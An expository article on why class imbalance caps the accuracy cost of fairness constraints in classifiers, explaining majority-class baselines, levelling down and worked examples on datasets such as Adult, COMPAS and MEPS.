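# Why class imbalance can make fairness interventions look cheaper: base rates, majority-class prediction and accuracy baselines

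## Class balance and how the cost of a fairness intervention is measured

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are models that sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Their predictions often differ by sex, race or age. A fairness intervention is a change to the data, the training or the predictions that aims to reduce such a difference. Researchers usually measure its cost as the drop in accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly. How large that drop can be depends partly on the data alone, especially on how evenly people are split between the two classes.

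Suppose that 98 of 100 loan applicants will repay. A model that predicts repayment for everyone is 98% accurate, and because it treats every group the same, it exactly meets several common fairness criteria. No model can be more than 100% accurate, so requiring a model to meet any of these criteria need not lower accuracy by more than two percentage points. If 50 of the 100 repay, the same argument only limits the loss to 50 points. A reported loss of one point is therefore half of the maximum in the first case and a fiftieth of it in the second.

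### The confusion matrix and the accuracy paradox

By convention, one of the two labels is called positive. A confusion matrix compares predictions with true labels using four counts: true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), which are correct predictions, and false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), which are wrong ones. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) write one matrix for each group. The group matrices add up to the matrix for the whole dataset, so each formula below works for a single group as well as for all n people.

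| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | share of people whom the model classifies correctly |
| Base rate, π | (TP + FN) / n | share of people whose true label is positive |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | share of people who receive a positive prediction |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of true positives-by-label whom the model finds |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of people with a negative label who receive a positive prediction |
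| True negative rate | TN / (FP + TN) | one minus the false positive rate |
| Balanced accuracy | (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 | 50% for any model that gives everyone the same label |

Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates: π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × true negative rate, where π is the proportion of people with a positive label. When π is 0.98, mistakes about the few people with a negative label barely affect accuracy. This is why the more accurate of two models can be the less useful one, a finding known as the accuracy paradox.

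Scaled up to 1,000 applicants, the loan example has 980 people who will repay and 20 who will default. Approving everyone is 98% accurate but catches no defaulters. A more selective model refuses 55 people, of whom 15 would have defaulted and 40 would have repaid. It makes 45 mistakes (the 40 wrong refusals and the five defaulters it approves), so its accuracy is only 95.5%. A bank that loses more on one default than it earns on three good loans would still prefer the selective model. Balanced accuracy also ranks that model higher, at about 85% compared with 50% for approving everyone.

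Constant prediction gives everyone the same label, and it is called majority-class prediction when that label is the more common one. The accuracy of majority-class prediction is m = max(π, 1 − π), the accuracy floor. The unconstrained classifier is trained for predictive performance alone, and its headroom is its accuracy minus the floor. In the loan example, an unconstrained classifier with 98.7% accuracy would have a headroom of 0.7 points.

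Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, built a family of datasets from real applications for online bank accounts, in which fraud makes up between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications, depending on the month. A model that labels every application honest is about 99% accurate but catches no fraud. Jesus and colleagues therefore measured how much fraud a model catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, instead of measuring accuracy. Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *NeuFAIR*, point out the same problem with Bank, a dataset on the marketing of term deposits. Predicting "no" for every client gives 88% accuracy, but the F1 score is zero or undefined. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the true positive rate.

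### Fairness criteria and interventions

A positive label can be bad for the person who receives it. In the fraud data, it means that the bank rejects the applicant. The 2021 paper *Bias in Machine Learning Software* defines a favourable label as one that gives its receiver an advantage, such as a loan or a job. The favourable label may be positive or negative, and it may belong to the majority or minority class.

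Three criteria recur in the literature. With Y for the true label, Ŷ for the predicted one, and two groups A and B, they are:

- Demographic parity, or equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B).
- Equal opportunity, or equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B).
- Equalized odds, or equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

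The disparity is the difference between the groups in the rate that the criterion requires to be equal. Equalized odds involves two such differences, and papers combine them in different ways. Dasu and colleagues take the larger one, while Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add them, so their scale runs up to 2. Disparities with the same name are therefore not always comparable across papers. Demographic parity is the most popular of the three criteria. Of the 341 publications surveyed in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort and colleagues, 2022), 136 measure demographic parity as the difference in selection rates, 91 measure equal opportunity and 51 measure equalized odds.

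Fairness interventions can act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to rare combinations of group and label. In-training methods, also called "in-processing", change how the model learns, often by adding a penalty for disparity to the loss function. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. Deleting sex or race from the data does little, because other features carry much of the same information.

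### Two ways to report the cost

The simpler report gives accuracy before and after the intervention, and the cost is the drop in percentage points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a risk score. The positive label means high risk, and the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With one threshold for both groups, the true positive rates are 71.8% in A and 47.4% in B, and the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Weighting the true positive rate by the share of positives and the true negative rate by the share of negatives gives accuracies of about 72.6% in A and 77.7% in B. Overall accuracy is 75.1%, which is what two groups of equal size would give.

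Separate thresholds can then equalise the error rates, but overall accuracy falls by 2.2 points, to 72.9%. Among people in group B whom the model flags as high risk, the share who truly are also falls, from 68.5% to 53.9%, which overall accuracy does not show. If the groups are equal in size, the overall base rate is 40% and the accuracy floor is 60%, so the model started about 15 points above the floor and lost 2.2 of them. In the opening loan example, meeting equalized odds could never lower accuracy by 2.2 points.

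A curve gives a fuller picture of how a fairness intervention affects accuracy. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) look for the most accurate classifier whose selection rates differ between groups by at most a tolerance δ. A large enough δ returns the unconstrained classifier, and δ = 0 requires demographic parity. Varying δ traces the Pareto front, the set of classifiers for which neither accuracy nor disparity can be improved without worsening the other. When 98% of people share a label, the entire front lies between 98% and 100% accuracy, however much disparity it spans.

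Researchers often have a scatter of trained models instead of a smooth curve. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) plots each model as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the gap between groups on the other. Tools for reducing disparity produced some of its most accurate models, so an intervention can leave measured accuracy unchanged or even raise it. This can happen because the unconstrained classifier in an experiment is rarely the best one possible.

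### Class imbalance, group sizes and group base rates

Papers use "imbalance" to mean different properties of a dataset. Class imbalance means that the overall base rate π is far from one half. Unequal group sizes mean that one group has more people than the other. Unequal base rates mean that the positive label is more common in one group than in the other. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) calls this last property "base-rate imbalance", which is easy to confuse with class imbalance. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, call it prevalence imbalance and distinguish it from group-size imbalance.

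The overall base rate is π = απ_A + (1 − α)π_B, where α is the share of people in group A, and π_A and π_B are the base rates in groups A and B. The accuracy floor, which is the accuracy of always predicting the majority class, depends only on π.

Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has all three properties. The counts in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) correspond to 30,527 men, of whom 9,539 have high incomes, and 14,695 women, of whom 1,669 do. Men are 67.5% of the people. The base rates are 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, and the equation gives an overall base rate of 24.8%.

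In other datasets, the properties don't occur together. One version of the bank-account data has a 90:10 split between age groups, with 1.1% fraud in each. Another has groups of equal size with fraud rates of 0.4% and 1.9%. Overall fraud is close to 1.1% in both, so the accuracy floor is almost the same, near 99%. Brzezinski and colleagues drew samples from Adult, including one with 55 high-income women, 55 low-income women, 495 high-income men and 495 low-income men. Women are a tenth of that sample, but the classes are balanced, so the floor is 50%.

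Unequal base rates put accuracy and demographic parity in conflict, since a perfectly accurate model selects each group at its base rate. On the Adult dataset, such a model's selection rates for men and women would differ by almost 20 percentage points. Small groups have little influence on a model trained on all groups together. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on where the groups' positive cases lie, the gap in true positive rates grows at least in proportion to the amount by which the larger group's share exceeds one half.

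Small groups also make the disparity hard to measure. In simulations with 20,000 data points, *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) found that the spread of the measured disparity across repeated runs is roughly inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so halving the share would about double the spread. When a dataset has a small minority group, a small loss of accuracy may therefore be reported alongside an imprecise disparity figure. This problem is separate from the effect of class imbalance, which limits how much accuracy an intervention can lose.

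### Majority shares in five standard datasets

Fairness research relies on a handful of datasets. Of the 324 experimental papers in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% use Adult, 51% use COMPAS (criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida) and 30% use German Credit. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) still plots its trade-offs on these three. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the majority class's share of each of these datasets, of Bank, and of MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. Each share is the accuracy a classifier would get on that dataset by always predicting the majority class.

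| Dataset | People | Majority label | Majority share | Favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | income of $50,000 or less | 75.2% | income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | no new offence | 54.5% | no new offence |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good credit | 70.0% | good credit |
| Bank | 30,488 | no subscription | 87.3% | subscription |
| MEPS | 15,830 | low use of health care | 82.8% | high use of health care |

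These figures vary slightly with how researchers clean the data. *Reranking individuals* (2024) uses a version of COMPAS with 5,278 people, of whom 52.2% have the low-risk label, and *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports that a constant classifier reaches 75.4% accuracy on its test portion of Adult. Less widely used datasets are more imbalanced. The majority class makes up about 89% of Law School, where most students pass the bar exam, and about 94% of KDD Census-Income, a larger dataset related to Adult, based on class ratios from Le Quy and colleagues.

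Some of the class shares also depend on how people assembled the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points out that the compilers of German Credit included extra bad credits to even out the classes, so the 70% share of good credits understates how common repayment was among the bank's borrowers. The $50,000 income threshold in Adult is arbitrary and rather high for 1994, and a lower one would have produced more balanced classes.

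In COMPAS and German Credit, the majority label is the favourable one, so majority-class prediction treats every defendant as someone who will not reoffend and every applicant as a good credit risk. On Adult, Bank and MEPS, it gives no one the favourable label, though "favourable" fits Bank poorly because the label only records whether a client takes a deposit account. Replacing a model that selects some people from each group with one that selects nobody is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one or more groups worse off and none better off. An accuracy of 70% or 87% does not by itself show whether a model gives the favourable label to everyone, some people or no one.

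## Why giving everyone the same prediction satisfies most fairness criteria

A bank that approves every loan applicant approves the same share of men and women, and so does a bank that refuses everyone. Many fairness criteria compare groups only by how often the model makes a positive prediction, either for the whole group or for its members with a given true label. Constant prediction makes that frequency the same in every group, either 0% or 100%. Other criteria compare groups by how well the predictions match the true labels, and constant prediction usually fails those when base rates differ.

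### Criteria that constant prediction meets

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) states demographic parity and equalized odds as forms of statistical independence between group and prediction. A constant is independent of everything, so it meets both. If Ŷ = 1 for everyone, then P(Ŷ = 1 | E) = 1 for any non-empty set of people E, and if Ŷ = 0 for everyone, the probability is 0. Different choices of E give the different criteria:

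- If E is a whole group, the probability is the selection rate, so demographic parity holds.
- If E is the people in a group with a positive label, it is the true positive rate, so equal opportunity holds.
- If E is the people in a group with a negative label, it is the false positive rate. Both error-related rates are then equal across groups, so equalized odds holds.

The proof does not depend on the sizes of the groups, their base rates or the quality of the data. With ten groups, equalized odds is a set of 20 equations, and constant prediction satisfies all of them. The proof requires only that each group contain people with both labels, since otherwise one of the rates has a denominator of zero. Constant prediction also satisfies individual fairness, which Chen and colleagues describe as similar predictions for similar people.

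Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that a model can reach parity by selecting the same share of each group, whether that share is 0%, 100% or anything in between. A lottery that selects each person with probability p has a selection rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of p in every group. Its accuracy is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), where π is the overall base rate. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and no lottery is more accurate than majority-class prediction.

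A model that scores people and selects those above a threshold also gives everyone the same prediction when the threshold is high or low enough. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Every group's curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is too high for anyone to pass, and ends at (1, 1), where everyone passes. Two groups' curves always share these two points, though they may share no others, so equalized odds always has at least these two solutions, which ignore the scores.

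### Criteria that it fails or leaves undefined

The table below uses the Adult data, where the base rate is 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, to show which measures differ between the groups when everyone gets the same prediction. Each cell gives the figure for men, then for women.

| What must be equal | Selecting nobody | Selecting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0%, 0%: equal | 100%, 100%: equal |
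| True positive rate | 0%, 0%: equal | 100%, 100%: equal |
| False positive rate | 0%, 0%: equal | 100%, 100%: equal |
| Accuracy | 68.8%, 88.6%: unequal | 31.2%, 11.4%: unequal |
| Precision: share of selected people whose label is positive | undefined | 31.2%, 11.4%: unequal |
| Share of rejected people whose label is negative | 68.8%, 88.6%: unequal | undefined |
| Positive predictions divided by positive labels | 0, 0: equal | 3.2, 8.8: unequal |

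A classifier that rejects everyone is correct for every person with a negative label, so its accuracy in each group is one minus that group's base rate. The accuracy gap between men and women therefore equals the gap in their base rates, about 20 points. Predictions are more accurate for women, whose base rate is lower, even though no woman gets the favourable label.

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) describe an extreme case in which everyone in one group is positive and no one in the other is. Giving everyone the same prediction still satisfies demographic parity, but it is wrong about everyone in one group and no one in the other. They also prove that under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For Adult, this lower bound is 19.9 percentage points, while rejecting everyone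 gives a sum of 42.6. The bound therefore allows for a classifier that satisfies demographic parity with far fewer errors, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

Precision is undefined when a model selects nobody, because the formula divides zero by zero. Brzezinski and colleagues enumerated all 553 million ways to fill in two groups' confusion matrices for 56 people and counted undefined results separately from equal ones. An evaluation that set undefined precision to zero would instead show equal precision for both groups.

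Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proves that when base rates differ, a model can meet at most one of three criteria: equalized odds, equal predictive value (the precision and rejected-people rows of the table), and an equal ratio of positive predictions to positive labels. The theorem excludes perfect and constant models, but constant models still do not meet all three criteria. Selecting everyone meets only equalized odds. Selecting nobody also meets the equal-ratio criterion, since the ratio is zero in every group, but it fails equal predictive value because the share of rejected people who are correctly rejected still differs between groups.

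Calibration applies to models that output a probability instead of a label. A score is calibrated within a group if 30% of the members who get a score of 0.3 have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a constant score is calibrated for a group only if it equals the group's base rate. On Adult, the base rate is 0.312 for men and 0.114 for women. Giving everyone the overall base rate of 0.248 is calibrated for the whole dataset, but too low for men and too high for women.

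Giving each sex its own base rate as a score restores calibration within groups, but it violates the version of equalized odds that Pleiss and colleagues use for scores. That version compares the average scores of people with the same true label across groups, and a man with a low income would now get 0.312 and a woman with a low income 0.114. If a decision-maker selected only people with scores above one half, they would reject everyone in both groups, and the error rates would be equal again.

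### Levelling down

Refusing everyone and approving everyone both have zero disparity under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but they affect people very differently. Among the 1,000 loan applicants in the earlier example, refusing everyone denies loans to 980 people who would have repaid, while approving everyone gives loans to those 980 and to 20 people who will default. Refusing everyone is 2% accurate and approving everyone is 98% accurate, because the favourable label is also the majority label. In the MEPS health data, the favourable label is rare, so selecting nobody is 82.8% accurate and selecting everyone is 17.2% accurate.

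Approving everyone can do harm too, since a default damages the borrower's credit record. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) criticises the standard group criteria for counting favourable decisions and ignoring their consequences. It also cites Hu and Chen's 2020 finding that enforcing equality can make every group worse off.

This is a form of what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making people equal by hurting some and helping no one is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find hard to accept. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the objection to machine learning with the example of a cancer classifier that tells every patient they are healthy. This classifier can be more than 99% accurate, and it meets equal opportunity because it misses all the cancers in every group.

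Levelling down can also be partial. Pleiss and colleagues describe a method that equalises one measure of error between two groups while keeping scores calibrated. It leaves the group with the higher error alone and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of the other group with that group's base rate. Suppose the two groups' errors are 0.3 and 0.2, and a constant score would give the second group an error of 0.5. Replacing a third of the second group's scores raises its error to 0.3, without improving predictions for the first group. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can meet this constraint with lower error, yet they find the result unsatisfactory because some people's predictions depend on chance.

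Egalitarians generally answer the objection by saying that equality is one value among several, so refusing everyone may increase equality and still be much worse overall. Defenders of parity criteria can also say that they meant parity only as a necessary condition for fairness. On this view, a disparity is evidence that something is wrong, but parity does not prove that a system is fair. They can therefore accept that the cancer classifier meets equal opportunity without calling it fair.

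The necessary-condition reply works well for audits, where someone examines an existing system and can consider other evidence. It is weaker when a developer makes parity a constraint in training. Training then selects the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint, without otherwise accounting for what happens to the people it classifies. The only disadvantage of constant prediction is lower accuracy, and when 98% of people share a label, the loss is at most two percentage points. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly consider parity useful as a diagnostic but not as a target. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats group criteria as checks for structural injustice, not as complete theories of justice.

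Another response is to change what the algorithm optimises. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) allows a fairness score that measures either the gap between groups or the outcome of the worst-off group, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares the two approaches in a model with a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Putting more weight on closing the gap can reduce acceptances in the advantaged group, while putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate. A Rawlsian measure based on acceptance therefore ranks approving everyone above refusing everyone. Used alone, it would always favour approving everyone, so only the decision-maker's own losses keep the acceptance rate down.

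Another option is to set a minimum rate for every group. Requiring a true positive rate of at least 60%, for example, would rule out refusing everyone. Someone still has to decide which rate to use and how high to set the minimum, and *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* notes that the idea of "levelling up" does not settle what should happen above the minimum.

### When the most accurate fair classifier is constant

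Giving everyone the same prediction always satisfies the parity criteria, but a more accurate classifier may satisfy them too. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study how each group fares under the best possible classifier. They assume that the decision-maker knows everyone's true probability of a positive label, so the results do not depend on the sample or the training method. They consider demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates one at a time, and treat a positive prediction as favourable. A criterion's target rate is the rate it requires to be equal across groups, and the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower target rate before any intervention.

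If the classifier may use group membership, the best rule under each of these criteria is a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier selects everyone whose probability of a positive label is above one half. Yang and colleagues prove that a constraint raises this threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group, unless the unconstrained classifier already satisfies it. Under demographic parity, each shift is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. In the Adult dataset, which is 67.5% men and 32.5% women, the threshold for women would move about twice as far as the threshold for men.

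Raising a threshold can only remove people from the selected set, and lowering it can only add them. The disadvantaged group's target rate therefore never falls, and the advantaged group's never rises. If the unconstrained classifier selects 20% of men and 8% of women, the best classifier under exact demographic parity selects the same share of both, between 8% and 20%. Anyone it adds from the disadvantaged group has a lower probability than those already selected from that group, so the group's precision stays the same or falls.

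Refusing everyone can therefore be optimal only if the disadvantaged group's target rate was already zero, and approving everyone only if the advantaged group's was already 100%. Class imbalance makes both situations more likely. When positive labels are rare, a group may contain nobody whose probability of a positive label is above one half. When 98% of applicants repay, the unconstrained classifier may already approve everyone in a group. Under the theorem, constant prediction can be optimal in these cases but doesn't have to be.

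The guarantee no longer holds if the classifier is not allowed to use group membership. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions explicitly on race or sex. People with the same features must then get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups, and can distinguish only two profiles. An applicant's chance of repaying depends on their profile, not on their group.

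| Profile | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 340 | 460 | 10% |

The most accurate rule approves everyone with profile 1, which is 32% of group A and 8% of group B. It correctly classifies 120 people with profile 1 and 720 with profile 2, for an accuracy of 84%. If the bank must meet demographic parity exactly, it needs equal selection rates in the two groups. When it approves a fraction a of profile 1 and b of profile 2, those rates are 0.32a + 0.68b in group A and 0.08a + 0.92b in group B. They are equal only when a = b, so the bank has to ignore the profiles. The most accurate way to do that is to refuse everyone, which is right 80% of the time and lowers group B's selection rate from 8% to zero.

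A bank that could use group membership would do better. It could approve all 40 people with profile 1 in group B and choose 40 of the 160 in group A by lottery. Both selection rates would be 8% and accuracy would be 81.6%. Only group A would lose approvals.

Yang and colleagues explain such cases using a flipping point for each set of features x:

ζ(x) = (η(x) − c) / ν(x)

Here η(x) is the probability of a positive label, c is the unconstrained threshold, and ν(x) is positive for features more typical of group A and negative for features more typical of group B. The decision for x changes when the penalty for disparity reaches ζ(x). In the bank example, ν is 1.2 for profile 1 and −0.3 for profile 2, so ζ is about 0.08 for profile 1 and 1.33 for profile 2. A small penalty therefore changes profile 1 from approval to refusal, which closes the gap long before the penalty is large enough to change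 profile 2 from refusal to approval.

The 40 people in group B with profile 1 are what Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, because their features look like the other group's. They lose their loans under a rule meant to help their group. Under the opposite ordering of flipping points, the classifier only adds people with features typical of the disadvantaged group, and neither group's target rate falls. When the orderings overlap, a group's target rate can fall below its original level at one tolerance for disparity and rise above it at a stricter one.

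The explanation for a constant prediction therefore depends on whether the model uses group membership. Suppose it does, and it selects nobody even though the best unconstrained classifier would select people from both groups. Then a more accurate model meets the same criterion, and the problem lies in the data or the training method. If the model cannot use group membership, selecting nobody may be the most accurate way to satisfy the constraint, in which case better training would not help. Yang and colleagues do not extend these theorems to equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once.

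## How the majority-class share limits the accuracy cost

Because constant prediction meets several fairness criteria, the accuracy floor limits how much accuracy those criteria can cost. Write A* for the accuracy of the unconstrained classifier and m = max(π, 1 − π) for the accuracy floor. The argument has five steps:

1. Constant prediction is available, because nothing stops the developer from giving everyone the same label.
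2. Constant prediction meets the fairness criterion.
3. Giving everyone the majority label has accuracy m.
4. The most accurate classifier that meets the criterion therefore has an accuracy of at least m.
5. Its accuracy cost is therefore at most A* − m, the headroom. Since A* cannot exceed 100%, the cost is also at most 1 − m, which equals min(π, 1 − π).

The limit min(π, 1 − π) depends only on the labels, while the headroom also depends on the model's accuracy. On Adult, the majority share is 75.2%, so the accuracy cost is at most 24.8 points for any model. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard logistic regression is 85% accurate on Adult, so the accuracy cost for that model is at most about ten points.

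### Testing the premises

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) points out that almost all practical models, including linear models and neural networks, can represent a constant function. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) call any constant classifier a trivial solution to the fair classification problem.

Outside requirements can still rule out predicting the majority class for everyone. A university with 500 places cannot admit every applicant, and the minimum true positive rate of 60% suggested earlier rules out selecting nobody. On the MEPS health data, where selecting nobody is 82.8% accurate, a developer could meet that minimum and still satisfy parity by selecting 60% of people by lottery. The lottery is only 43.4% accurate, so the guaranteed accuracy drops by almost 40 points.

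The second premise holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not for predictive parity (equal predictive value), which is partly undefined when every prediction is the same. Xian and Zhao exclude predictive parity from their framework. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) widens the definition to include constant predictions, but the wider definition also allows a rule that approves everyone in the group with the higher base rate and rejects everyone in the other.

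Constant prediction also violates equal accuracy when base rates differ, and enforcing that criterion can reduce accuracy by far more than the cap of min(π, 1 − π). Suppose that all 90 applicants in group A will repay, and that eight of the ten in group B will, but the bank cannot tell which eight. Approving everyone is 98% accurate and no model can do better, so the headroom is zero. But accuracy is 100% in group A and cannot exceed 80% in group B. To make them equal, the bank would have to refuse 18 applicants in group A who would have repaid. Overall accuracy would fall to 80%, an 18-point loss when the cap is two points.

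Always predicting the majority class gives an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data, but only on the data that supplied the base rate. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call this the trivial accuracy in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. A developer chooses the majority label from past data, and the balance can change. On COMPAS, where 54.5% of defendants did not reoffend, a shift of five points would make reoffending the more common outcome. Such a reversal is much less of a worry on a dataset with a 98% majority.

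### When the cost reaches the cap

The actual loss of accuracy can be anywhere below this cap. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for the best possible classifier depends on how closely a person's probability of having a positive label aligns with their probability of belonging to a particular group. If the features that predict repayment carry no information about sex, demographic parity between men and women doesn't reduce accuracy, however balanced the classes are. The loss is large when the same features predict both repayment and sex.

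In the earlier bank example with two profiles, where the bank could not use group membership, demographic parity used up the whole headroom of four points. Pinzón and colleagues show that equal opportunity can do the same even when the classifier knows each person's group. Scaled up to 800 loan applicants, one of their examples is:

| Group | Profile | Applicants | Will repay | Will default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
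| A | 1 | 300 | 135 | 165 |
| A | 2 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

Approving everyone gives the correct decision for 520 people, or 65%. The unconstrained classifier refuses the 300 people in group A with profile 1, because most of them will default, and gives the correct decision for 550 people, or 68.75%. The headroom between the two is therefore 30 people, or 3.75 percentage points.

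Those refusals include 135 of the 210 people in group A who would repay, so the true positive rate is 36% in group A and 100% in group B. To lower group B's rate to 36%, the bank would have to refuse about 199 applicants there who would repay. It would avoid at most one defaulter for every three of these refusals, so it would lose at least 132 correct decisions to keep a gain of 30. If the bank refused only some of the 300, the gain and the loss would shrink in proportion. The most accurate rule with equal true positive rates is therefore to approve everyone, which loses accuracy equal to the headroom.

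The example works because nobody in group B is more likely to default than to repay. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a classifier can meet equal opportunity and still beat the floor if each group has some people whose probability of a positive label is above one half and some below. Starting from constant prediction, one can then change the prediction for a few people in each group, which raises accuracy in both, and adjust how many are changed so that the true positive rates stay equal.

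No classifier can be more accurate than always predicting the majority class if everyone's probability of the positive outcome is at least one half, or if everyone's is at most one half. For example, if 98% of applicants repay and even the riskiest have a 60% chance of repaying, approving everyone is the most accurate rule available. Approving everyone also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so requiring any of them doesn't reduce the maximum accuracy.

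The accuracy loss from a fairness constraint can also have a lower limit. Under demographic parity on Adult, overall error is lowest, at about 6.5%, if all of the 19.9 points in Zhao and Gordon's bound fall on women, the smaller group. A perfect classifier would therefore lose between 6.5 and 24.8 points of accuracy. The lower limit doesn't require a model with 85% accuracy to lose any, because its error is already 15%.

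Measured accuracy losses can be far below the cap. Ding and colleagues tested post-processing on ACSIncome, a newer census task similar to Adult. The post-processing reduced the gap in selection rates between White and Black people from 17.7 points to 0.3, and accuracy fell 2.5 points, from 81.7% to 79.2%. About 63% of people in ACSIncome have the majority label, so the cap was around 18 points. When they repeated the experiment in each US state separately, the loss ranged from less than one point to nearly five.

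### Methods that fall below the floor

The cap applies to the most accurate fair classifier, so a particular method may do much worse. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a widely used post-processing tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to several datasets. On Law School, enforcing demographic parity between racial groups lowered the accuracy of gradient boosting (a model that combines many small decision trees) by 15.9 points, from 91.0% to 75.1%. Logistic regression lost 14.8 points, but a random forest lost only one. About 89% of students in Law School pass the bar exam, so predicting that everyone passes would have been far more accurate than the constrained gradient boosting model. It would also have had no disparity between groups, while the constrained model still had a disparity of 1.4 points.

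On MEPS, all three constrained models were also less accurate than always predicting the majority class, which is 82.8% accurate. The best unconstrained model was 85.9% accurate, about three points above that baseline, and the constraint lowered the three models' accuracy by 7.1 to 13.3 points.

These losses come partly from a change in thresholds, not only from demographic parity. The unconstrained models used the default threshold, while the tool chose thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, on which predicting the same class for everyone scores only 50%. On Lending Club loans, for example, 20% of borrowers default, but the share that gradient boosting flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model also tuned for balanced accuracy, which the study did not include.

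A tool that minimised ordinary error would not have this problem, as the geometry in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows. By applying thresholds, or choosing randomly between them, a model can reach any pair of false positive and true positive rates inside the convex hull of a group's ROC curve, the smallest convex region containing the curve. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the solutions lie where the groups' regions overlap. That overlap includes always predicting positive and always predicting negative, so its most accurate point is no less accurate than the majority-class floor, at least on the data used to choose the thresholds.

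Readers of fairness papers can rarely check whether a method was less accurate than always predicting the majority class. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found only four publications that used a constant classifier as a benchmark.

### Reducing a disparity partway

Many interventions reduce a disparity without removing it, and a similar limit applies to them. Take the unconstrained classifier, pick a random share q of people, and replace their predictions with the majority label. Let r be the rate of positive predictions in some set of people, such as all women or all women with high incomes. The new rate is

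(1 − q)r + qc,

where c is 1 if the majority label is positive and 0 if it is negative. The term qc is the same for every group, so it cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from another's. The gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all shrink to 1 − q times their original size. Majority-class prediction is right for a share m of the randomly chosen people, so overall accuracy becomes

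(1 − q)A* + qm.

As q rises from 0 to 1, accuracy moves in a straight line from A* to m. Cutting a disparity from d to e requires q = 1 − e/d, so the most accurate classifier with a disparity of at most e has a cost of at most

(1 − e/d)(A* − m).

Suppose a model with 85% accuracy on Adult selects 20% of men and 8% of women. Replacing half of its predictions with "low income" lowers the selection rates to 10% and 4%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to six. Accuracy falls by about five points, to 80.1%. No woman gains from the change, and half of the women the model had selected lose the favourable label.

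The result does not hold for every measure of disparity. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's, and US employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. In the Adult example, the ratio stays at 40% after the replacement because both selection rates fall by half. If the majority label were positive, the ratio would move closer to 100%.

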